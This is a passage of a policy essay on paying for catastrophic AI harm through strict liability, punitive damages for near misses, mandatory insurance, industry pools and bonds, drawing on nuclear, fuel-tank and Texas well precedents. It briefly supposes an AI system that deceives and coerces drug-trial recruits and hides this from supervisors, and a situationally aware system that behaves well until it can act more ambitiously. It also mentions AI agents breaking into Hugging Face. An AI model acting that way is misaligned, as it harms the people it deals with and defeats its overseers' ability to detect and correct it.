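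Congress might also prevent states from passing the ARCH Act. In September, senators were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for AI developers and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Whether it would also override state liability rules depends on its wording. LawAI, a legal research institute, has advised senators to include a clause preserving existing liability claims in any federal AI law.

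Anthropic has supported a form of liability that depends on fault. In a 2024 letter about a California safety bill, it accepted that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan "falls short of best practices or relevant standards" and this contributed materially to the catastrophe. Weil objects that a developer could follow every known best practice and still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's letter supports his objection, because Anthropic described AI safety there as a young field in which best practices are still a subject of original research.

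Google argued in comments to the White House in March 2025 that a developer often has little control over how customers use its model and should not be held responsible for their misuse. That month, OpenAI proposed that developers who cooperate voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. These positions are in the companies' financial interest, but Google's argument is somewhat persuasive when a customer has changed the model or removed its safeguards.

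### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability does nothing about harm that a firm could never pay for. Weil proposes charging the firm for that harm earlier, when a smaller accident shows that it was risking a catastrophe. The court would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, equal to the expected value of the harm that the firm risked causing others but could not have paid for.

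In his example, a company uses an AI system to recruit people for a risky drug trial. The system deceives and coerces them and conceals this from its supervisors, and 100 participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, or $2 billion in expected harm. That $2 billion is split among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

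The same method works in the $20 billion example. A firm worth $1 billion leaves $19 billion of the harm unpaid. If it takes efficient care, the chance of the accident is 0.1% a year, so the expected unpaid harm is $19 million a year. If a near miss occurs in half of all years, each award has to be $38 million.

If safety spending reduces near misses in the same proportion as disasters, a firm careless enough to make disasters ten times as likely also has ten times as many near misses and pays ten times as many awards. With the correct award, the $1 billion firm chooses the efficient $46.1 million of safety spending on its own. A court that misjudged the chance of disaster by a factor of ten would set the award at $3.8 million or $380 million.

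| Award per near miss | Safety spending a year | Yearly chance of accident | Safety spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $200 million |
| $3.8 million | $7.4 million | 0.69% | $145 million |
| $38 million | $46.1 million | 0.1% | $66 million |
| $380 million | $91.2 million | 0.01% | $93 million |

In this example, even an award that is wrong by a factor of ten is better for society than no award. The last column omits a further cost of the excessive award. It raises the firm's own yearly cost to $111 million, so a firm earning $80 million before accident costs would close, even though its activity would be worth continuing under the correct award.

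Weil responds to doubts about the estimate by arguing that every safety policy relies on one, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it can examine how a particular system failed. The comparison with regulators is fair, but a jury can't revise its decision later the way a regulator can revise a rule.

The method also needs many near misses for each disaster. The example has 500. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $1.9 billion, which a firm worth $1 billion cannot pay. More generally, Weil says that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. Nobody knows this ratio for AI. He points out that a system aware of its situation might behave well until it could do something far more ambitious, which would leave few near misses.

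A developer might also find it cheaper to prevent or hide small incidents than to make a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges that measures that reduce small harms may do less to reduce large ones. With awards as large as $380 million, hiding incidents is the greater danger, so the proposal depends on outsiders being able to learn about them.

American law would have to change first. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The size of the awards is a harder problem, because state legislatures cannot override the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the drug trial is 200 times the compensation. State legislatures might do better to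 enact a civil penalty based on the risk, paid to the state instead of the victims.

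## Mandatory insurance and industry pools

Even under strict liability, victims cannot recover more than the developer is able to pay. A legislature can address this by requiring developers to buy liability insurance before they train or release a model. Victims can then claim against the insurer, which has a reason to check how careful the developer is. But insurance can also make the developer less careful, an effect known as moral hazard. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how the insurer sets the premium.

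### How the premium changes the safety budget

In the $20 billion example, a firm with $1 billion of assets and no insurance spends nothing on safety. Suppose the law makes it buy $10 billion of cover from an insurer that can observe its care and charges exactly the expected payout. The firm now pays for the $10 billion through its premium. It can also still lose its own $1 billion, because the harm exceeds the cover. With x and p(x) again standing for safety spending and the chance of an accident, it minimizes this sum, in millions:

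x + p(x)·10,000 + p(x)·1,000

The firm behaves as if it had $11 billion at stake. It spends 20 × ln(11/2), or $34.1 million a year, which lowers the chance of an accident to 0.18%. Its premium is $18.2 million.

If the insurer charges the same premium however careful the firm is, more safety spending no longer lowers the premium. Only the firm's own $1 billion then affects its choice, so it again spends nothing. An insurer that foresees this must charge $100 million a year to break even.

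| Firm's assets | Insurance | Safety spending a year | Yearly chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | None | $0 | 1% |
| $1 billion | $10 billion, flat premium | $0 | 1% |
| $1 billion | $10 billion, premium reflects half of the change in risk | $22.0 million | 0.33% |
| $1 billion | $10 billion, premium follows care | $34.1 million | 0.18% |
| $20 billion | None | $46.1 million | 0.1% |
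| $20 billion | $10 billion, flat premium | $32.2 million | 0.2% |
| $20 billion | $10 billion, premium follows care | $46.1 million | 0.1% |

A flat premium doesn't make the small firm more careful, and it makes the rich firm twice as dangerous. But it lets victims of the small firm collect $11 billion instead of $1 billion, and the $100 million premium drives out firms whose business isn't worth the danger. Without insurance, a yearly profit of $11 million before accident costs was enough to keep the small firm in business.

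When the premium depends on how careful a firm is, the firm also pays for a higher risk of disaster while its present managers are still in charge. If the insured $1 billion firm cancelled its $34.1 million safety budget, its premium would rise by about $82 million at the next renewal.

### What insurers do besides setting prices

An insurer can inspect the firm, refuse to cover it, or make cover conditional on particular precautions. Many cyber insurers, for example, require multi-factor authentication. Trout reports from conversations with people in the industry that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million.

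He also cites a study of American drivers who agreed to let their insurers monitor them in exchange for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer when monitored.

Deductibles, which leave the first part of each loss with the customer, are more contested. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that a deductible is an absence of insurance, so insurers deserve no credit if it makes customers more careful. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour a great deal. The dispute matters little in the $20 billion example, because no deductible the $1 billion firm could afford would put more than $1 billion at stake.

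### Evidence from underground fuel tanks

Fuel leaking from underground tanks at petrol stations can contaminate drinking water. American rules require tank owners to show that they can pay for a cleanup. Many states helped by setting up public funds that charged owners about the same whether their tanks were old or new.

Michigan's fund ran out of money in the mid-1990s, and tank owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for leak-prone tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used 14 years of records on individual sites and found that the switch to private insurance reduced the frequency of leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. Owners had closed or replaced risky tanks to avoid the higher premiums.

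In a companion paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther explain why fines had done less. Small owners could escape a fine by going bankrupt, and regulators had too few inspectors to check every site. An insurance mandate addressed both problems because the insurer could pay and had its own reason to check the sites.

This is good evidence for risk-based premiums, but leaks, like toxic spills, are common enough for insurers to count, and insurers can learn a lot from a tank's age and construction. Trout also cites studies of Chinese pollution insurance in which covering frequent, minor pollution had at best a weak benefit and sometimes made firms less careful.

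### The Price-Anderson system

Nuclear power is a closer precedent, because American insurers began covering reactors before any commercial reactor had a serious accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in the industry and guarantee the public some compensation. The amounts below are from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

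| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Operators of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158.0 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same operators, up to $7.9 million more per reactor | about $0.75 billion |
| Anything above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

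Operators pay retrospective premiums only if an accident somewhere in the country uses up the first layer, and none has ever had to. An operator would owe at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the full charge would take more than six years to collect, and victims might have to wait. A subsidiary with few assets might also default, which is why GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined the insurance rules for plants owned by limited liability companies.

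Claims and legal costs from the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came to about $71 million, within the first layer of insurance, which was then $140 million. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. A draft of the commission's 2021 report to Congress lists $29 million of the $71 million as expenses.

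The same draft collects the operators' own estimates of the off-site costs of the most extreme accidents at their plants, which range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The upper figure is more than three times the cap. The Congressional Research Service calculates that an accident involving three reactors would raise the cap to $47.8 billion, less than a third of the forecast cost of Fukushima.

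American law achieves nearly the same result as Japan's exclusive liability by having the reactor's insurance policy cover anyone liable for an accident. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, a 1959 paper for actuaries, Butler gives the example of an aircraft that crashes into a reactor, where the reactor's policy would also cover the aircraft's owner. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents companies in the industry, says this arrangement makes claims easier to settle. After a severe release, operators must also give up most of their legal defences, so they face something close to strict liability.

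Putting all the liability in one policy also helps insurers. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a single meltdown won't trigger hundreds of an insurer's other policies. The drawback is that a supplier whose faulty valve causes an accident may pay nothing to the victims.

The system also imposes only a weak direct penalty on an operator that causes an accident. An operator with one reactor that caused a $20 billion accident would owe about $166 million towards the victims' claims, the same as a one-reactor operator on the other side of the country. In the $20 billion example, a firm with so small a stake spends nothing on safety, but nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful, including the potential loss of the reactor and strict regulation. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while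 supporters say it gives victims a dependable source of money.

### Setting a price without accident data

In 1957 the federal government published estimates of the possible consequences of a major reactor accident. Butler reports that some experts refused to estimate the probability, while others gave figures from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion a year for each reactor. Estimates of property damage ranged from $500,000 to $7 billion.

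The insurers formed two pools, one of shareholder-owned companies and one of mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders. Together the pools offered $60 million per site, about three times what Butler thought the whole market would previously have offered any customer. The federal government promised up to $500 million more. Congress began replacing that promise with the retrospective premiums in 1975.

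Butler admits that the pools' pricing was largely "flying by the seat of your pants." The pools looked at the cost of insuring large bridges and ocean liners, and at what banks charged for promising to lend money on request, which was $150,000 to $300,000 a year on $60 million. They then set a price for a hypothetical reactor and adjusted it for each real one according to its type, use, power, location and containment. Their quotes for $60 million of cover ranged from $30,500 to $364,000 a year.

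Because the pools' insurers expected some of these prices to be wrong, they put roughly 70% of each premium into a fund for losses and returned whatever remained after ten years to policyholders. This let them set cautious premiums without keeping a windfall if they had overestimated the danger. But the refund depended on the whole industry's losses, so a careful operator got no more back than a careless one that had paid the same premiums.

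The pools' successor, American Nuclear Insurers, adjusts premiums to the individual plant. Its engineers inspect the sites it covers, partly to gather information for pricing, according to its *Engineering for Safety*. Trout reports that the insurer's plant ratings correlate with government inspection reports and with a private industry safety index. In 2025 the average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. The highest quotation in Butler's paper was 0.61% of the limit.

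Insurers may have judged the danger of reactor accidents better than the government. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. However, the premiums probably included an extra charge for uncertainty, so some of that accuracy may have been luck.

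The nuclear record shows that insurers can price a hazard with almost no accidents to count, if they can inspect it and if their own exposure is small. But after inflation, the private cover they offer per site is not much larger than it was in 1957. Reactors also change slowly, whereas an inspection of an AI model may be out of date within months.

### Trout's narrow, deep mandate

Trout compares two ways of requiring AI insurance. The first would make many developers and businesses buy about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm. He expects insurers to compete for these customers by underpricing the cover, and to wait for claims instead of studying the hazard. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed, and the largest companies would insure themselves.

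He prefers a mandate that applies only to the few frontier developers and covers only specified catastrophes, with coverage limits of $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or harm from biological and chemical weapons. Only financially strong insurers would qualify, and a developer could not use a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its parent company.

Private insurers would probably not sell this much cover at first. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, and none to offer much more than $500 million. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Per dollar of cover, that is about 27 to 45 times what nuclear operators pay.

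He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten them with a more expensive alternative, an association in which the government makes insurance companies share the risk. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so it has no reason to overcharge them, and it could borrow engineers from each developer to assess the others' models.

Nuclear operators already run such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage at the plants. Members must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety lessons. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the institute took warnings that a company had ignored to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the removal of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

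NEIL, a mutual that insures nuclear plants, can charge members up to ten times their yearly premium after heavy losses, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*. It requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, so that they can pay. Some AI startups could not meet that requirement without tying up much of their cash. An AI mutual would also have only a handful of members, so one disaster could hurt all of them at once.

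Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems and would benefit from more demand for it. The company did not fund the paper, and he had made a similar proposal in 2024 as an independent researcher. The main doubt about his plan is that cover considered large in the insurance market would still be small compared with the harm. In the $20 billion example, $2 billion of cover with premiums based on care raises the $1 billion firm's safety spending from nothing to $8.1 million. Reaching the efficient level of $46.1 million would take $19 billion of cover.

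For the richest developers, $2 billion is too small to matter as compensation, so Trout's argument rests on scrutiny by insurers. If a developer underestimated the danger, or neglected it to keep up with rivals, an insurer that disagreed would charge it a yearly premium. BP lacked this outside scrutiny at Macondo because it had insured itself.

### The objections from cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, an expert on cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers would provide much scrutiny. They cite cyber insurance, which covers companies against hacking and data theft. Cyber insurers have struggled to tell well-defended companies from poorly defended ones, so they base premiums heavily on easily checked facts such as a customer's size and industry. The same could happen with AI, where attackers and the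 technology both change quickly and developers have most of the expertise.

A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm, by making lawsuits against its customers harder to win. After a data breach, cyber insurers often direct the customer to a lawyer who supervises the technical investigation. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people in the industry for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* and found that these lawyers often stop investigators from writing a report, because a court might order the company to hand it over. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next breach.

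Trout accepts that insurers would find it hard to price one developer's safety, but replies that they could still refuse cover to a developer that lacked specific protections. Even a crude premium based on the scale of a developer's business would discourage excessive activity, as the flat premium does in the $20 billion example. He also points out that a government agency would face the same shortage of expertise. However, an agency can demand information by law, while an insurer can ask for it only as a condition of cover.

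The financial record of cyber insurance is better than its safety record. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premium income that year. Trout concludes that they price the total risk reasonably well. But their policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes, so their profits are weak evidence of how they would handle a mandate that forbade such exclusions. Insurers did badly with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American commercial policies usually included terrorism at no extra charge, and insured losses from the attacks came to $32.5 billion.

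Abraham and Schwarcz argue that competition leads insurers to invest too little in prevention. If one insurer spends money making a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that customer a lower premium the next year. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can do better, and Trout relies on this exception. A mutual or association that was the only seller of catastrophe cover would keep the benefit of its research.

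If the law requires proof of negligence, an insurer with a monopoly could gain by keeping its industry's safety standards low, because courts often judge a firm by what its industry normally does. The insurer might avoid paying for research that could reveal better precautions. Under strict liability, low standards would not reduce the claims it had to pay, so a legislature should settle the liability rule before it requires insurance.

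### The market for AI cover

Insurers have begun to separate AI from the other risks they cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and management liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. An exclusion is useful if it makes clear which policy applies, as in nuclear power, but there a specialist pool covered what the ordinary policies left out.

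Specialist AI insurance is a small market so far and mostly covers ordinary business losses. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling cover through the Lloyd's of London market for businesses whose AI tools perform worse than promised, and Trout's employer began offering up to $50 million in cover to companies that sell or use AI agents. Insurers have something to measure for these policies because a customer can test in advance how often a chatbot makes mistakes, but they learn little from them about the chance of a catastrophe.

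The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources thought the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 1.5% of the harm in the $20 billion example.

### Making other developers pay

Friedman proposes shared residual liability to address the shortage of insurance. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would owe the rest. He models the idea on the retrospective premiums in the Price-Anderson Act.

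Suppose five developers are worth $5 billion each, and one causes the $20 billion accident. It pays $5 billion, and each of the others pays $3.75 billion. Victims recover everything, but the developer at fault still loses only its own $5 billion. If it chose its own safety budget, it would still spend $18.3 million a year.

The improvement has to come from the other four developers. If the first developer spent the efficient $46.1 million instead, the others' combined expected loss would fall from $60 million to $15 million a year. This would cost the first developer about $12.8 million a year, after allowing for its own lower risk. The others could pay it that sum and still gain about $32 million a year together. They could also set safety rules together or report a reckless rival to the regulator.

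Monitoring within an industry pool depends on developers being able to see what their rivals do. They guard their methods closely, and competition law may limit what they can agree on. Each also has an incentive to leave the monitoring to others. A startup with few assets would benefit most, since the richer members would pay for nearly all the harm it caused. The members would need a way to impose conditions on it, such as an inspection before each release. The pool would not cover a developer abroad that never joined.

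### The state as insurer of last resort

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the state cover losses no private insurer will accept, and charge developers for the coverage. Governments usually step in after a disaster, and charging in advance would make developers pay for that protection.

Any developer training a model above a size threshold would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. To set the fees, the government would survey independent experts, insurers and the developers themselves on the chance of particular disasters. Because developers would want to give low answers, Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an estimate and predicts how others will answer, and an answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. People tend to expect their own view to be more common than the group predicts,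 so an honest answer is usually the best choice, provided that most others are honest too.

Most respondents in Trout's proposal would be independent experts, and a developer's own answers could be left out when setting its fee. A developer that gave falsely low answers would then lower only its rivals' fees. The method rewards sincerity, but sincere experts can share the same mistake. Unlike a nuclear insurer, the government would have few near misses to check their answers against.

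Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the computing used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Two developers with equally large models would pay the same even if only one had good safeguards, unless the government also adjusted the fee for each developer's precautions. Trout identifies the same weakness in the early nuclear programme, in which the US government charged operators for its indemnity by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so safer operation earned no discount.

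His answer is partly to reduce the danger for everyone. The government would use the fees to top up developers' contributions to safety research, with a larger top-up for projects that several developers support. Under the usual formula, quadratic financing, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. This favours research that is useful to the whole industry, which a single developer has little reason to fund. The government would have to watch for developers who secretly split one contribution among several names.

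### Design choices and signs of failure

Some of the most important choices are in the wording of the policy. The $500 million limit for a nuclear site applies to the whole life of the policy, and Butler explains that the original pools also counted their legal costs against it. At Three Mile Island, expenses made up about 40% of the total paid. A legislature that wants the money to reach victims should require the insurer to pay defence costs separately and to restore the limit after each claim.

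Mandatory insurance can also leave people without cover if the policy ends before they are harmed or make a claim. A claims-made policy covers only claims made while it is in force. If a developer publishes a model's weights, then goes bankrupt and stops paying premiums, someone harmed by a copy two years later would have no insurer to claim against. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens while it is in force, even if the claim comes later, but it would not cover this harm either. Developers of open-weight models should therefore have to pay for several years of cover at release.

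| Choice | Better design | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who may insure | An outside insurer with a strong credit rating, or a mutual | A developer's captive writes the policy |
| How to set the premium | Inspected safeguards, as well as size | Developers with very different safeguards pay the same rate |
| What to cover | Named catastrophes that the insurer cannot exclude | New exclusions appear at each renewal |
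| How much to cover | A share of the estimated harm, reviewed every year | The limit stays the same while models become more capable |
| How to inspect | The insurer's own engineers test the models | The insurer relies on a questionnaire |

Large companies have ordinary reasons to use captives, which save overhead and provide direct access to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. But a premium paid to a captive stays in the corporate group. In the $20 billion example, a $20 billion firm that moved $10 billion into a captive would have the same total stake as before, and no outsider would have examined its safety. A captive can still be acceptable if it passes most of the risk on to reinsurers that do their own inspections.

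Checklist compliance is harder to detect because a developer with complete paperwork looks much like a safe one. The regulator can compare the insurer's ratings with later incidents, as researchers did with nuclear plants. It can also ask how often the insurer has raised a premium, refused cover or made a developer change a model before release. An insurer that has done none of these in several years is probably collecting premiums without reducing the danger.

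## Bonds posted before the harm

A regulator can also make a firm put up money before a dangerous activity starts. The firm gets the money back if nothing goes wrong and forfeits it if a specified harm occurs. The margin that derivatives traders post works similarly.

The word "bond" covers three arrangements that give a firm different reasons to be careful. In a cash assurance bond, the firm's owners put their own money in escrow, an account that a third party controls. In a surety bond, a specialist company charges a yearly fee to guarantee payment, and if it has to pay, it tries to recover the money from the firm. A catastrophe bond is a security that pays investors high interest, but they lose their money if a defined disaster happens.

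### Costanza and Perrings's flexible bond

Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed that a firm pay for the environmental damage it is known to cause and post a bond for the damage it might cause. The bond would equal the best current estimate of the largest potential damage. It would earn interest in escrow until the firm proved that the suspected damage had not occurred and would not occur. Otherwise the money would pay for repairs and compensate victims.

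When a firm must post a bond covering the worst harm that hasn't been ruled out, not knowing how bad the hazard is costs it money. Suppose a firm has posted $20 billion, and money in escrow earns four percentage points a year less than the firm could earn elsewhere. The bond then costs it $800 million a year. If a study proved that the worst accident would do only $5 billion of harm, the firm would get back $15 billion and save $600 million a year.

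A firm that has posted a bond gains only from research that finds less danger than people feared, so it may fund reassuring studies and drop worrying ones. In *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, Costanza and Cornwell (1992) propose that a quasi-judicial body decide on refunds using the latest independent evidence. That body would also need access to the studies a firm abandoned, and the power to raise the bond when new evidence showed greater danger.

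Costanza and Cornwell accept that bonds favour large companies but consider this desirable, because a business that cannot take financial responsibility for a danger should not pass it on to the public. Small firms could post bonds jointly or switch to safer activities. Their precedent is construction, where the Miller Act of 1935 requires contractors on federal projects to post performance bonds. But a building has a price and a completion date, so officials know how large the bond should be and when to return it.

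### What a bond changes in the $20 billion example

The $1 billion firm spends nothing on safety, and moving its $1 billion into escrow would not change that, because an accident would still cost it the same amount. The deposit would still protect victims, because the owners could no longer pay the money out as dividends.

A cash bond changes how much a firm spends on safety only if it adds money that victims could not otherwise have collected. Suppose the owners raise another $4 billion and put it in escrow. With $5 billion at stake, the firm spends $18.3 million a year on safety. The yearly chance of an accident falls from 1% to 0.4%, and expected harm falls from $200 million to $80 million a year.

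Costanza and Cornwell think that tying up money costs a firm little on average, because the firm loses only the difference between the interest in escrow and what it could have earned elsewhere. But even a small difference is expensive on a large bond. At four percentage points, the $4 billion bond costs $160 million a year. The bond reduces expected harm by $120 million a year, and society gains $101.7 million after subtracting the extra safety spending. The bond therefore pays for itself only if the difference is less than about 2.5 points. At four points, no cash bond of any size would pay for itself in this example.

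If the four points are not a complete loss to society, that comparison makes the bond look worse than it is. Someone else can use the money in escrow, and part of the higher return elsewhere compensates investors for bearing risk.

The cost of the bond also closes some businesses that do more harm than good. A firm earning $100 million a year before accident costs is profitable without the bond, although it causes $200 million of expected harm. With the bond, its yearly costs are $198.3 million, so it closes. Closing is better than operating carelessly, but with efficient care the business would have cost society only $66.1 million a year and been worth continuing.

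A surety bond would spare the owners from raising $4 billion, but Costanza and Cornwell put the usual fee at 1% to 5% of the bond, or $40 million to $200 million a year. No surety company is likely to guarantee $4 billion against a hazard for which insurers offer a few hundred million at most.

### Why firms and regulators struggle with bonds

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy 1991; published in a journal in 1993) discusses three limits to these bonds: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. It draws on economists' work about bonds that workers might post and forfeit if they shirk.

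When workers post bonds, moral hazard can affect the employer too, since it can keep a bond by falsely accusing the worker of shirking. An agency with a small budget might similarly be tempted to keep a firm's bond on weak evidence, so forfeited money should go to victims, not to the agency that decides the case.

A firm faces a liquidity constraint when it cannot raise the cash for a bond. A startup worth $1 billion would struggle to persuade investors to contribute $4 billion that it could not spend. The firms whose behaviour a bond would change most are therefore the least able to post one. The law may also restrict what an agency can demand, and legislators may leave the amounts unchanged for decades.

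Shogren and colleagues use farm pollution as their example. Runoff from many farms mixes in the same water, so an agency cannot easily tell whose bond to take. The same difficulty would arise if criminals used several developers' models in one attack.

Wages that rise over time may also motivate workers. The equivalent for a firm might be a licence that becomes more valuable with each safe year and that the firm loses after an accident. Such a licence requires no cash in advance, but it does little to deter a firm that expects to fail soon anyway.

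### The Texas bond requirement

The best evidence on bonds comes from *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019), a study of oil and gas producers in Texas. Wells can contaminate groundwater if their owners abandon them unplugged. Texas introduced bonds in 1991, but firms with good compliance records could pay $100 a year instead, and others could pay 3% of the bond amount, according to the Texas legislature's House Research Organization. In 2001 legislators extended the bond requirement to every producer.

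*Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports that a firm had to post a bond of $2 per foot of well depth, or a flat $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for more. Of the firms with bonds, 97% bought them from surety companies or banks. The yearly fee was usually 1% to 2.5% of the bond, but it could exceed 10% to 15% for firms with weak finances or poor safety records. On a $25,000 bond, a sound firm would pay $250 to $625 a year, and a risky one could pay $3,750 or more.

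Each firm had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The state set the renewal month by the anniversary of the firm's first application, so a firm could not avoid the rule by renewing early. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that renewed just before and just after the requirement began, and compare the output of bonded and unbonded firms in the same month. The figures below come from the *Online Appendix* to Boomhower's paper.

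| Outcome | Before the requirement | After the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Firms leaving the industry in a year | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Exits among the smallest fifth of firms | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Exits among the largest fifth of firms | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Wells abandoned by departing firms | About 16 a month | About 3 a month |
| Output of the smallest 80% of firms | | About 5% lower |
| Violations of water protection rules | | About 24% lower |
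| Blowouts per active drilling rig | | 69% lower |

After the bond requirement took effect, most of the exiting firms' production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. In the first year, 12.8% of the smaller firms' most productive leases changed operators, compared with 3.9% in neighbouring years. Violations by small drillers fell, while those by large drillers barely changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

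The evidence is weaker for blowouts and violations, because Boomhower could only compare the years before and after the law passed, and something else might have improved safety at the same time. The fall in blowouts was still large, at 51%, when compared with neighbouring Louisiana. Boomhower also found that the other rules Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural.

Texas's bonds probably worked because surety companies charged risky firms more, which drove many of them out of the market. The bonds were for at most $250,000, far too little to cover a blowout, which can cost tens of millions of dollars. Sureties could tell which firms were risky because Texas had thousands of producers with public compliance records. A surety judging five AI developers would have much less information.

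### Bonds too small to pay for the damage

The Texas bonds screened firms well but were too small to pay for cleanup. A firm with 99 wells could post $50,000, or about $505 per well, while plugging a well costs thousands. The Texas lawyer John McFarland wrote on his blog that legislators had last revised the amounts in 1991. The state later sought $100 million of taxpayers' money to plug abandoned wells, according to the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Bipartisan bill to cap unplugged Texas oil wells*. In May 2025, legislators sent the governor a bill to make companies take more responsibility for inactive wells (Texas Public Radio, 2025).

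Costanza and Cornwell describe reclamation bonds so small that some mining companies saved money by forfeiting them instead of restoring the land.

The collapse of Wyoming's coalbed methane industry left the state with almost 4,000 abandoned wells and a cleanup bill far larger than the bonds it held. Wyoming raised its bonding requirements in 2015, and the advocacy group Accountable.US (2023) says the industry has flourished since. DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting, Faltering Oil and Gas Firms Are Leaving a Multi-billion* reports that the research group Carbon Tracker estimated that bonds covered roughly 1% of expected cleanup costs across the United States. Rob Schuwerk of Carbon Tracker says that states have the most bargaining power before they grant a permit.

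European environmental agencies also found that the public too often paid for cleanups because companies' financial guarantees failed, according to IMPEL (2017), a network of regulators. Boyd, who reviewed American rules for the research institute Resources for the Future, found that financial guarantees improve both deterrence and the recovery of costs. But he criticizes rules that let a company qualify by showing healthy accounts or a promise from its parent company, since either can lose its value before the harm occurs.

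A hazard also has to remain covered by a bond after it is sold. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examines hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Wells with little remaining value were especially likely to go to firms with little value, and transferred wells were less likely to be plugged. A regulator can prevent this by keeping the seller's bond until the buyer posts an equal one. The same rule could apply when a failing AI company sells its models.

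### Catastrophe bonds for AI developers

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest that investors could use catastrophe bonds to cover AI disasters that insurers will not, as they already do for some hurricanes and earthquakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also lists these bonds among the possible tools for extreme AI risks.

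A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon, like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happened, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. Victims would not have to rely on the seller's ability to find the cash, as the banks that bought swaps from AIG did.

The contract could define a catastrophe by the damages a court awards, by a measurable event, or by total losses across the industry. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a contract triggered by any unauthorized AI access might have paid within weeks, even though the harm was small. One triggered by a court award would not yet have paid, and industry losses would probably not have reached the threshold. Reti and Weil suggest freezing the money when a measurable event occurs and releasing it to victims when a court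 finds liability.

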